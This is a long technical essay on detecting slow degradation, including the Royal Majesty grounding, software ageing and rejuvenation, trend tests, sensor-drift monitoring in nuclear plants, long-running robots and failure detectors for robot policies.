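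To catch bad GPS data, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were nearly identical and the alarm could not go off.

On earlier voyages, the GPS signal had sometimes failed for a few minutes, making the displayed position jump, and the alarm had usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping" and knew how to deal with it. The NTSB thinks this experience with sudden errors led the officers to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver itself. The alarm could not detect the slow error on this voyage.

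The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the marking. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed other equipment would check for this marking. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard did not specify how a receiver of this kind should report that it had switched to dead reckoning.

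### Warnings on the ship

When the GPS signal failed, the receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had never connected its external alarm. For the rest of the voyage its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates from the same screen every hour to plot the ship's position on a chart, but they all testified that they had not noticed the letters. The hourly plots were not an independent check on the automation, because they used the receiver's coordinates and so repeated its error.

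An automatic logger at the back of the bridge recorded the fault almost from the start. From 13:11 on the first day, it logged only two GPS courses, 197° and 000°, and a speed of 12.7 knots, while the ship was steering about 336°. Investigators used this record to date the failure, but the logger had no alarm attached.

The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which found its position from radio stations on land, independently of GPS. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, the Loran-C position was about a mile south-east of the GPS one. That is hard to reconcile with the grounding, because by then the ship must have been many miles west of its GPS position. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers. The autopilot received both positions but used only the one the crew had selected. An automatic comparison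 of the two positions, which engineers call a residual test, might have prevented the accident.

The depth alarm was another independent check. The crew normally set it to sound when there were less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting used in harbour. At the normal setting, it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

In the last few hours, the crew also had visual evidence. At about 18:45 the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

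The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the next buoy. When the master asked, he said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the proper lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and the NTSB found that he would have seen the island on a 12-mile setting.

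At 20:42 one of the fishing boats radioed a cruise ship, giving the *Royal Majesty*'s true position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, since the call was not urgent and the position was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was. Because he was wrong about his position, a correct warning seemed to be meant for another ship.

The ship's written bridge procedures required officers to call the master at once if a navigation mark did not appear by the expected time. The missing buoy met that condition, but the officer who had to apply the rule trusted the display more than the buoy's absence. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in watching a system that never failed, and research on vigilance supports that concern. The second officer took manual control only at about 22:20, when the ship suddenly veered off course.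 The master reached the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

### The limits of accident reports as evidence

Accident reports give their strongest evidence on how a failure happened and in what order. GAO examined the Patriot's program code and checked the correction by repeating the key calculations. After the grounding, investigators tested the ship's receiver and found that breaking the antenna connection put it into dead reckoning within two or three seconds. That test and the logger's record leave little doubt about how and when the navigation failed. But Skeel's explanation suggests that GAO's account of the Patriot was incomplete.

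The evidence about what people noticed and thought is weaker. Because the ship grounded in international waters, the NTSB could not summon witnesses or demand records itself and had to rely on information from a Coast Guard inquiry. Much of its account of what happened on the bridge comes from officers whose conduct was in question. The NTSB learned of the fishing boats' call only after the hearing and never established whether the second officer had heard it.

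An accident report also cannot prove that removing the drift would have prevented the harm. A freshly restarted Patriot could have tracked the Scud but might still have failed to destroy it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9% of Patriot engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16%. The Army had not collected the performance data needed for a better estimate.

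Accident reports also cannot show how often drift is harmless or how often somebody catches it, because investigations usually start only after serious harm. If GPS cables had come loose on 1,000 voyages and crews had noticed in time on 999 of them, there might still be only one accident report. The Israeli measurements and the chopping episodes are examples of errors that people caught, but they appear in these reports only because disasters followed.

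Few records exist of the harmless cases. *Embarrassments due to rounding error* reports that a request for examples for a talk on rounding errors brought 64 messages within two days, but that these contained surprisingly few incidents. Such errors may rarely do harm, or people may rarely trace failures back to them.

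## Ageing tests on long-running software

Engineers can also study slow degradation before it does harm by running a program for days or weeks and recording its condition. They call it software ageing when an unmodified program becomes slower or more likely to fail the longer it runs.

The program's state gets worse even though its code stays the same. *Software Rejuvenation* (Trivedi and Vaidyanathan, 2004) lists the usual causes. A program with a memory leak allocates memory and never frees it, which leaves less for later work. Fragmentation leaves free storage in pieces too small to use. A program may never release its lock on a file, which blocks other programs that need the file. Rounding errors can build up, as in the Patriot's clock, and a counter can exceed the largest number its register can hold.

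### When a planned restart pays

Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping a program on purpose and restarting it in a clean state before it fails. AT&T did this with a system that collected telephone billing data. Their model has four states:

- Healthy: the program works and is not yet at risk of failing.
- Failure-probable: it still works but can now fail at any time.
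- Failed: it is down until somebody repairs it.
- Restarting: it is down briefly for a planned restart.

Repair and restart both return the program to the healthy state. Suppose a service stays healthy for 10 days on average, then spends an average of 3 days in the failure-probable state before it fails. A repair takes 2 hours and a planned restart takes 10 minutes. If the operator always waits for failure, each cycle has 2 hours of downtime in 314 hours, or 56 hours a year. If the operator can detect the start of the failure-probable state and restarts at once, each cycle has 10 minutes of downtime in about 240 hours, or 6 hours a year.

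The operator usually can't see when the program starts to degrade, because it still works, but can restart it at a fixed interval instead. The table assumes that the time spent in each working state follows an exponential distribution, as in the original model.

| Restart policy | Downtime per year (hours) |
|---|---|
| Never, repair after failure | 56 |
| Every day | 70 |
| Every 3½ days (the best fixed interval) | 43 |
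| Every week | 47 |
| As soon as the failure-probable state begins | 6 |

Daily restarts are worse than no restarts because most of them interrupt a healthy program. Restarting every 3½ days helps because a program that has just started is certainly healthy, while an older one may have entered the failure-probable state, so the program's hazard, as seen from outside, rises with age. If the program had the same average life but a constant hazard, restarting every 3½ days would increase downtime from 56 to 71 hours.

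Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi (2000), in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, extended the model to other distributions. They measured the waiting time from the start of the failure-probable state and proved that, if the hazard in that state is constant or falling, the cheapest policy is to restart either at once or never, so a delayed restart can be best only if the hazard rises. Hamilton's estimate of a falling hazard for AI agents would therefore count against planned restarts only if it described individual runs and not just a mix of easy and hard tasks.

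### Estimating time to exhaustion

Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998), in *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, monitored Unix workstations at Duke University for about 53 days. Every 15 minutes, their software recorded free memory, swap space (disk space used as overflow memory), and the sizes of several system tables. They looked for trends with the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every reading with every later one, adding 1 if the later reading is higher and subtracting 1 if it is lower. For the readings 5, 7, 6 and 9, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so the score is 4. A score far from zero suggests a trend.

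Garg and colleagues estimated the rate of change with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of readings. In this example it is about 1.2 per reading. A single extreme value has little effect on the median but can badly distort an ordinary fitted line. Because computer use follows daily cycles, they used a seasonal version of both methods, which compares readings only with others from the same time of day.

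Dividing what remains of a resource by its rate of use gives an estimated time to exhaustion:

| Workstation | Change in free memory (KB per day) | Days until exhausted | Change in used swap space (KB per day) | Days until exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossby | −252 | 162 | +267 | 1,024 |
| Velum | −188 | 337 | +418 | 585 |
| Jefferson | −972 | 70 | +577 | 826 |

On Rossby, swap space was filling slightly faster than memory was running out, but it would have lasted six times as long because there was much more of it. A monitor that compared only the rates would have wrongly identified swap space as the resource that would run out first.

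The study did not test these forecasts, because the shortest estimate was 70 days and none of the three workstations failed during the 53 days. Four other machines had 12 outages in total. Garg and colleagues linked most of these to exhausted memory or swap space, or to another machine's failure. They inferred the causes from readings taken just before each outage and left out failures with no sign of exhaustion, so the study can't show what share of failures came from ageing. They also acknowledged that the estimates did not fully explain when machines failed, because sudden surges, regular cycles and interactions between resources matter too.

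### An overloaded web server

In *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server*, Grottke, Li and colleagues (2006) tried to speed up ageing by overloading an Apache web server. The server could handle about 390 requests per second, and they sent it 400 per second for 25 days. They took readings every five minutes, collecting 7,208 observations of each measure. Response time rose by 0.061 milliseconds per hour, or about 37 milliseconds over the experiment.

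The memory readings were harder to interpret. Free memory went up, although a leak should reduce it. Grottke and colleagues suggest that the overload had already pushed free memory close to its minimum, so the system kept moving inactive processes to disk. Used swap space grew by 7.7 KB per hour, about as fast as free memory did, so some of that growth may also have come from these moves rather than a leak.

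Swap use also dropped sharply every Sunday at about 4 a.m., when a routine job that archived the server's logs killed and replaced Apache's worker processes, in effect an accidental weekly restart. A straight line fitted to these data would have underestimated the growth between restarts. A model that included the weekly cycle, fitted to the first two weeks, predicted the main features of swap use over the remaining 11 days.

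Overloading a server is a simple kind of accelerated test. Engineers have long tested hardware under extra stress so that it wears out sooner, and *A Systematic Differential Analysis for Fast and Robust Detection of Software Aging* (Matias, Andrzejak and colleagues, 2014) cites software versions of two such methods. An accelerated life test measures the time to failure, while an accelerated degradation test measures how fast a sign of wear grows. Both assume that stress speeds up the same process that occurs in normal use. This assumption can fail, as it did in the Apache experiment, where the overload itself changed what the free-memory reading meant.

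### False alarms in trend tests

A rising trend does not prove that a program is ageing. For *On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging* (2013), Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly requested and released memory, leaking it 0%, 0.5% or 1% of the time. They took a reading about every nine seconds for 5,000 seconds, at three levels of load.

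The system's total free memory showed a trend almost constantly, whether or not the program leaked. The program's own memory use was a better indicator, but a test on the latest 40 readings still raised false alarms and often missed real leaks, even after 3,000 seconds. Random variation produces many short runs of rising or falling values, which a test on a short window can flag as trends.

Using all the readings since the start worked better. At low and normal load, a test on heap usage (the memory a program has requested while running and not yet released) reliably separated leaking from leak-free runs after about 2,000 seconds. But at high load, the test began to raise many false alarms on a leak-free program after about 3,000 seconds. A healthy program may also need more memory as it runs, and a trend test can't distinguish that growth from a leak.

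Requiring several tests to agree should remove some chance findings. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) counts a trend only if the Mann-Kendall test and two others detect it. But all the tests use the same readings, so they can all flag healthy growth as ageing.

Matias and colleagues, including three of the four critics, proposed comparing a new version of a program with an earlier version known to be sound. Both run under the same load, and the test raises an alarm only if the new version's memory use stays well above the old one's. In four-hour trials with artificial memory leaks, they ranked seven ways of processing the readings. CUSUM came first in eight of nine tests under constant load but in only two of nine under varying load. In the hardest case, a 0.1% leak at low load, the best method took about 16 minutes to detect the leak under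 constant load and an hour under varying load.

The baseline in those trials was the same program with the leak switched off. Most operators won't have such a good comparison. In *Software Aging Detection Based on Differential Analysis*, Matias, de Sena and colleagues (2016) moved to a real workload and tested three versions of a widely used application, with a leak-free version as the baseline. The equivalent for an agent would be to give the same task to a long-running copy and a fresh one.

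Another problem is autocorrelation, meaning each reading closely resembles the one before it. A program's memory use now is almost the same as it was five seconds ago, so thousands of readings may contain little independent evidence. An ordinary Mann-Kendall test assumes that the readings are independent, so it overstates the evidence for a trend. Grottke and colleagues used the ordinary test for response time, although in their own model, readings from more than seven hours earlier still helped to predict the next one. Their estimate of the rise is therefore less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests.

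### Fixed schedules and measured conditions

Aircraft regulators have ordered fixed restart schedules where a fault depends on running time alone. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to switch off the power on Boeing 787s at regular intervals. After 248 days of continuous power, a counter in the generator control units would overflow, and the aircraft could lose all its alternating current. A counter of hundredths of a second takes about that long to reach 2^31, the limit for a signed 32-bit integer. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Aircraft Power* reported that Boeing had found the fault and that all four units would shut down together, in any phase of flight. Having four units offered no protection, because units switched on at the same time reach the limit at the same time.

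The Airbus A350 had a much shorter limit. After problems in service, analysis showed that some of its electronic systems could lose contact with the aircraft's network after 149 hours of continuous power. Operators reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. In 2017, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered repeated power cycles on the ground, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) addressed the same fault.

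A fixed schedule suits these faults because the limit is known, restarting on the ground is easy and no monitor is needed. Performance might not decline beforehand anyway, since a counter can work normally until it overflows. But a schedule leaves the fault in place and depends on people following it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the 787 restarts with a requirement to install new software, and EASA revised its A350 order after Airbus developed a modification.

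Ageing that depends on workload has no such fixed limit. A server may wear out in three days during a busy week but last a month under light use. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan describe two policies for clusters of servers. One restarts the machines in turn at a set interval, and the other restarts a machine when its measurements predict trouble. Apache can also replace a worker process after it has handled a set number of requests. Grottke and colleagues found that replacing each process after 250 requests cut the server's capacity from 390 to 370 requests per second, while replacing it after 750 had no measurable effect on capacity.

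In the earlier example, restarting on condition cut downtime to 6 hours a year, but only with a perfect monitor. A monitor that detected just 30% of failure-probable periods and never raised a false alarm would result in 43 hours of downtime, about the same as the best fixed schedule. One that detected every such period but also raised a false alarm once a day would result in about 66 hours, more than never restarting. Whether condition-based restarts are better therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

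### Ageing in AI systems

Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, tested the software that loads a language model onto a graphics processor and answers requests. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six setups for 36 hours each. They counted a trend as ageing only if it passed both a Mann-Kendall test and a check on its slope, each corrected for autocorrelation. The correction was large because readings every five seconds for 36 hours give about 26,000 values, but the autocorrelation they found made these equivalent to only about 130 independent values.

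Memory use grew in every setup, from 1.8 KB per hour in a current version of the serving program vLLM to 157 KB per hour in an older version running inside NVIDIA's Triton server. Since all the setups ran the same model, Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the difference to the software around it. They ran each setup only once, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

Users would have noticed nothing, because response times, output speed and error rates stayed almost flat, and even the fastest leak would add only about 110 MB in a month. A memory monitor would have found a real trend with no practical effect over that period. Cotroneo and Cukic did not measure whether the model's answers became less accurate, so their results show ageing in the serving software but cannot show whether competence decayed.

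Their results also suggest that heavy load is a poor way to speed up ageing tests. A basic server leaked 31 KB per hour when overloaded and 103 KB per hour under light load. The leak seems to have depended more on elapsed time than on the number of requests, and an overload test would have underestimated it.

Programs written by language models can age too, which matters when an agent runs its own code for days. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran four such applications under long workloads. Memory use rose in all four, and response times fluctuated or got worse in several. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) also found rising memory use in most of its tests, but some human-written programs aged as much or more. The human-written programs were not exact equivalents, so the comparison doesn't show which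 kind ages faster.

### What an agent loses in a restart

Giving a language-model agent a fresh context is like restarting a program, because it removes the accumulated text and the old errors in it. A web server can usually discard its working memory because each request is independent, but an agent's context also records what it has finished, which approaches failed and what the user has ruled out. The text that causes the decay may also be text the agent needs to continue its task.

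Huang and colleagues also proposed restarting long computations from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's earlier state, to improve the chance of finishing. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, by Garg, Huang and colleagues, combines checkpoints with preventive restarts to finish a program sooner. An ordinary program can save its state exactly, but an agent that starts with a fresh context has to rely on files, notes or a summary, and a summary can leave out something the job needs.

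A checkpoint can also preserve the fault. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first serious error usually came long before the symptom, so a checkpoint saved just before the symptom would probably contain the error. An earlier checkpoint might not, but restoring it would lose more work. When a system runs as several copies, restarting one may leave its state different from the others, as Tech Briefs explains for replicated servers.

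A fresh context also does not fix every kind of decay. An agent that reloads an outdated price from its notes will use the wrong price again, and restarting a robot does not repair its worn tyres.

Losing task state can cancel the benefit of restarting. For the agent whose accuracy falls from 99% to 97%, restarting halfway without losing any work raises the chance of finishing from about 13% to 22%. If losing any essential information ruins the job, restarting helps only if the handover preserves all of it at least 60% of the time.

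## Health monitoring of robots and their sensors

A robot's sensors can degrade while its software still works correctly. Engineers usually look for such faults by calculating what a sensor should read, using other sensors or a physical model of the robot, and subtracting that from the actual reading. They call the difference a residual. A healthy sensor's residuals vary randomly around zero. A fault shifts them away from zero or makes them more variable.

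### The innovation test

Many robots use a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, to combine their sensor readings. The filter estimates the robot's state, such as its speed, and keeps a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. At each step it predicts the next reading, and engineers call the difference between the actual and predicted readings the innovation.

Suppose a delivery robot has two sources of information about its speed. Its inertial unit measures acceleration, which gives changes in speed, and its wheels give the speed directly from how fast they turn. Ten times a second, the filter goes through these steps:

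1. Predict the speed from the last estimate and the inertial unit. Say the prediction is 1.00 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.03.
2. Calculate how far the wheel reading should stray from the prediction by chance. If the wheels have a standard deviation of 0.04, the variance of the innovation is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, and its standard deviation is 0.05.
3. Subtract the prediction from the wheel reading, square the result and divide it by 0.0025.
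4. Raise an alarm if this number exceeds a threshold.
5. Otherwise, move the estimate towards the wheel reading by 0.03²/0.0025, or 36% of the innovation.

If the sensors are healthy and their errors are normally distributed, the number in step 3 has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 10.8 only 0.1% of the time. If the wheels slip on a wet floor and the reading is 1.20, the number is 0.20²/0.0025 = 16, and the alarm sounds. A reading of 1.08 gives 2.6, so the filter accepts it and raises the estimate to about 1.03.

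With several sensors, the same test uses ν<sup>T</sup>*S*<sup>−1</sup>ν, where ν is the list of innovations and *S* is their covariance matrix. The number of degrees of freedom equals the number of readings. At ten tests a second, even a threshold with a 0.1% false alarm rate produces a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, so engineers often sum the test values over a longer window and compare the total with a threshold.

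### How a slow bias escapes the test

Now suppose that the wheel reading rises by 0.0001 metres per second at each step while the robot's true speed stays at 1.00. After 200 seconds the wheels read 1.20, the same error that set off the alarm when it appeared all at once. But the filter has corrected its estimate 2,000 times by then, and the estimate now rises as fast as the reading. It lags the reading by 0.0001/0.36, or about 0.0003 metres per second. That is less than a hundredth of the innovation's standard deviation, so the test raises no alarm even though the estimated speed is 20% too high.

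This happens because the filter has to allow for small errors in the inertial unit, and a slow drift in the wheel readings looks just like those errors. Running a CUSUM on the innovations hardly helps. Detection would take about 600,000 steps, or nearly 17 hours, by the delay approximation with the same threshold as before, and by then the wheel speed readings would be about 60 metres per second too high. Giving the inertial unit more weight would make the innovations larger, but the estimate would then absorb more of that unit's drift.

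A second set of wheel sensors would not help either, because it would count the turns of the same worn tyres. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm had the same weakness. A laser scanner that locates the robot against the walls on a fixed map is a better check, because its error does not build up with distance. If the tyres have worn by one per cent, the distance calculated from the wheels drifts from the laser's by one centimetre per metre travelled. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in the laser position, the gap passes the 0.1% limit of 33 centimetres after about 33 metres. The test has to use the distance calculated from the wheels alone, because once the filter merges in the laser data, the two positions agree again.

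### Calibration drift in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has studied slow sensor drift for decades. US plants traditionally take their safety sensors out of service at each refuelling, about every two years, and check them against known inputs. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* (Coble, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) puts the cost at $3,000 to $6,000 per calibration, with 50 to 150 calibrations at a typical plant. More than 90% of transmitters are within tolerance when checked. The work can also do damage, for example when a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position. A sensor that drifts soon after one calibration can stay wrong until the next.

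Online monitoring compares the sensors while the plant is running. If several sensors measure the same quantity, the simplest estimate of the true value is their average. Suppose three pressure sensors read 100.0, 100.2 and 103.0 because the third has drifted. The average is 101.1, so the third sensor's residual is only 1.9, and the two healthy sensors appear to read about one unit too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006) uses the term spillover for this shift of the estimate towards the drifting sensor's reading.

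A method from the Electric Power Research Institute reduces spillover by weighting each sensor by the number of others it agrees with. With a tolerance of one unit, the first two sensors in the example get a weight of 1 and the third gets 0. The estimate is then 100.1, and the third sensor's residual is 2.9.

Neither method can detect a drift that all three sensors share. At unit 3 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, oil leaked slowly from a group of identical pressure transmitters between March and October 1987, and the whole group drifted in the same direction. The commission's review identified no other case, but the industry's plan for online monitoring still included a manual calibration of at least one sensor from each group at every refuelling.

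### The Multivariate State Estimation Technique

Argonne National Laboratory's Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET) compares sensors that measure different but related things. Engineers first store snapshots of all the sensor readings from periods when the plant was healthy. During operation, MSET estimates each sensor's reading by combining the snapshots, weighted by how closely they resemble the current readings. Suppose a pump's speed and motor current match snapshots taken at a flow of 50 litres per second, but the flow meter reads 53. The flow estimate will be close to 50, but probably slightly above it because the faulty reading also affects the comparison. Including more sensors in the model generally reduces this effect.

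MSET then applies a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, to each sensor's residuals. Like CUSUM, the test adds up log-likelihood ratios, but it has two limits. If the total reaches the upper limit, the sensor is classed as faulty. If it reaches the lower limit, the sensor is classed as healthy and the test restarts. For a false-alarm probability α and a missed-alarm probability β, the limits are approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 0.1% and β at 1%, they are +6.9 and −4.6. If the test is set to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and a shift of that size occurs, the total rises by an average of 0.125 per reading and reaches the upper limit after about 55 readings.

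The test has the shortest possible delay when the noise is random and normally distributed. Real residuals are often correlated with the ones just before them, so MSET filters out this correlation before applying the test.

Argonne National Laboratory reports that MSET identified a slow-responding sensor at the Crystal River 3 plant in Florida about three months before the operators noticed anything. The sensor's average reading looked normal, so a simple limit on the reading would not have caught the fault. The lead time is unusually long, but Argonne chose this example to illustrate its own method and gives no count of false alarms or missed faults.

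MSET also depends heavily on its stored snapshots. If a sensor had already drifted when engineers recorded them, MSET treats the sensor's wrong readings as healthy. If the plant enters a condition that none of the snapshots cover, healthy sensors may produce large residuals.

US regulators were slow to approve online monitoring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the general idea in 2000 but set 14 conditions, including that the method must distinguish a drifting sensor from a real change in the plant. Britain's Sizewell B was using online monitoring by 2012, but Coble and colleagues found that no US plant yet had the licence change needed to do the same. The commission approved a procedure for pressure transmitters in August 2021. AMS Corporation's *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021) includes a question from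 the commission's staff about a small number of transmitters that drifted in the unsafe direction, in records that compared monitoring with later manual calibrations. AMS, which sells the technology, has since reported licence changes for six reactors.

MSET spread to other fields, including aerospace, manufacturing and ship propulsion. Kenny Gross, one of its inventors, later applied it to computer servers at Sun Microsystems. In a 2002 experiment, Gross and colleagues deliberately made a server leak memory, and MSET detected the problem from more than 50 measures of load, queue length and response time. MSET avoids one weakness of the trend tests for software ageing. If memory use rises because the load has risen, the residual stays near zero, provided the stored snapshots include similar loads.

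### Robots that ran for weeks

Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, describe wheeled robots that patrolled an office in England and guided visitors and residents in a Vienna care home. Over four deployments, the robots ran for 104 days and covered 116 kilometres. A run ended when a robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed unplanned help from an expert. The 36 runs in 2014 averaged about 28 hours. The seven runs in 2015, after the team had made its software more robust, averaged about nine days, and the longest lasted 28 days.

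Most of the failures in 2014 were software crashes and deadlocks. In 2015, two runs ended because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of problems with other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed. Hawes and colleagues do not attribute any of these endings to gradual decline. But they measured only how long the robots ran and how much of the permitted time the robots spent on tasks, not how well the robots did the work, so a robot could have become worse at its tasks without shortening its run.

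The robots' logs contained far more evidence than the list of ended runs. In the 2015 deployments, seven runs ended, but the navigation software recorded 2,288 attempts to recover from a problem. It counted 900 of these attempts as successful, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel.

| Problem | Recovery attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| No clear path | 1,700 | 707 |
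| Bumper pressed | 325 | 177 |
| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 16 |

Tracking recovery attempts would have given a monitor hundreds of times as many events, and so a much better chance of detecting a slow decline. The monitor would also have had to allow for changes in the surroundings, because the successful recoveries clustered around doors and desks, where navigation was difficult.

The STRANDS robots also limited sensor drift when they recharged. Whenever a robot docked, its software reset its estimated position to the dock's known location, so position errors could grow only between charges. Like a restart, this reset removes accumulated error, but it removes only one kind and keeps the robot's other data.

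Long operation also improved some skills. The office robot learned to predict people's destinations from the first fifth of their path. Hawes and colleagues tested these predictions on a later week. The robot's F1 score, which combines missed and false predictions, was 0.29 after training on the first week's data and 0.53 after training on five weeks' data. A monitor for long-running robots therefore has to allow for a baseline that improves.

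*The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports 3,199 short deployments of the CoBots, four robots at Carnegie Mellon University, between 2011 and 2014. The robots covered 1,006 kilometres in about 1,280 hours. In about 94% of the deployments, nobody had to correct the robot's estimate of its position. With the first localisation method, a robot travelled an average of 4.8 kilometres between corrections. With a later method, which also used furniture missing from the map, the average was 8.1 kilometres.

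More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre of a deployment. Biswas and Veloso attribute this largely to operators who entered the wrong starting position. A hazard that stayed constant, rather than falling with distance, could also produce this figure, because the average deployment was only 0.31 kilometres long. If the lengths followed an exponential distribution, about 80% of all the distance travelled would lie within the first half-kilometre of a deployment, and a constant hazard would put the same share of corrections there.

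When a robot needed a second correction, it usually came within half a kilometre of the first. Biswas and Veloso think this is because even the operators found it hard to enter the right position. A person's correction can therefore introduce a new error.

Every night, a script processed the CoBots' logs and emailed the developers a summary. It listed each correction and calculated position errors in two ways, by matching laser scans to the map and by comparing the robot's position with markers on the ceiling. The markers provided an independent check because the robots did not use them to navigate. These nightly errors could have revealed a slow loss of accuracy, but Biswas and Veloso published them by floor, not by date, so the published results do not show whether accuracy changed over time.

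### Failure detectors for learned policies

Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a neural network, often trained on human demonstrations, that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Engineers cannot write a physical model of what such a network should do, so its monitors compare each attempt at a task with earlier attempts.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor called Sentinel for robot policies that plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, so Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts differ, adds up the differences over the attempt and raises an alarm if the total passes a limit set from successful attempts. A robot can also fail with consistent plans, for example by putting an object in the wrong place, so Sentinel also sends video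 to a vision-language model, which checks whether the robot is making progress. On simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, comparing plans alone caught 44% of them, and the full system caught 93%.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful attempts alone what camera images and robot positions normally look like, and gives unfamiliar ones a high score. The alarm threshold changes during an attempt because some stages of a task vary more than others.

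*SAFE* (2025) covers vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. Its detector uses the activity in the last layer of the policy network and learns from both successful and failed attempts. In one simulated attempt, this activity moved into a region associated with failure when the robot dropped a pot.

| Monitor | Main tests | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
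| Sentinel, by Agia and colleagues | Pushing a chair, 20 real attempts | Caught all 10 failures, with 1 false alarm in 10 successes | 9.6 seconds into the attempt, on average |
| FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues | Four simulated tasks and two real ones | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots | Usually before a successful attempt would have finished |
| *SAFE* | Simulated tasks and 13 real ones | Ranked a failure above a success 78% of the time on new simulated tasks | Early in the attempt, possibly before a person would call it a failure |

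The accuracy figures are not comparable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. The FAIL-Detect figures also use the best of several signals in each setting, and an operator who must choose one in advance should expect a lower score.

None of the three gives dependable advance warning of failure. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. In *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper.

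Later detectors are designed to give earlier warning. *ActProbe* (2026) uses the size of the planned movements, and how much they change from one plan to the next, to predict failure. *ReAP* (2026) also predicts risk from the actions a robot is about to take, instead of recognising failures in images.

All of these detectors look for failure within a single attempt, which typically lasts seconds or minutes. The FAIL-Detect test most like a sensor fault involves a sudden change, in which a simulated camera jumps 10 centimetres upwards partway through an attempt. If a gripper wears out over several weeks, a detector may raise more alarms, but it starts afresh with each attempt and does not track how often it raises them.

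An operator could feed the alarms into a CUSUM, but the detector's errors would make it slow to detect a decline. Suppose a detector catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 24% of successes. If the robot's failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, the alarm rate rises only from 26.6% to 29.2%. Detecting that change would take about 5,400 attempts, compared with 446 if somebody graded every attempt.

Changes in the surroundings would make the alarm rate even harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues crumpled a towel or replaced it with one of a new colour, most of the methods they tested became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Many of the successful attempts were slow or jerky, so the alarms may have reflected a real loss of quality as well as the unfamiliar scene. Recalibrating on recent successes would reduce false alarms, but doing so every week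 could let the standard fall along with the robot's performance, much as the Kalman filter absorbed the wheel error.

### Simplex and the safe fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if the machine can do something safe in response. In the Simplex design, a form of runtime assurance that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, trusted one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, where control laws from the older 747 served as a backup for the new flight-control software.

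Suppose a robot is moving towards a staircase at 1 metre per second and its brakes can slow it by 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes once the robot is within 1.1 metres of the edge.

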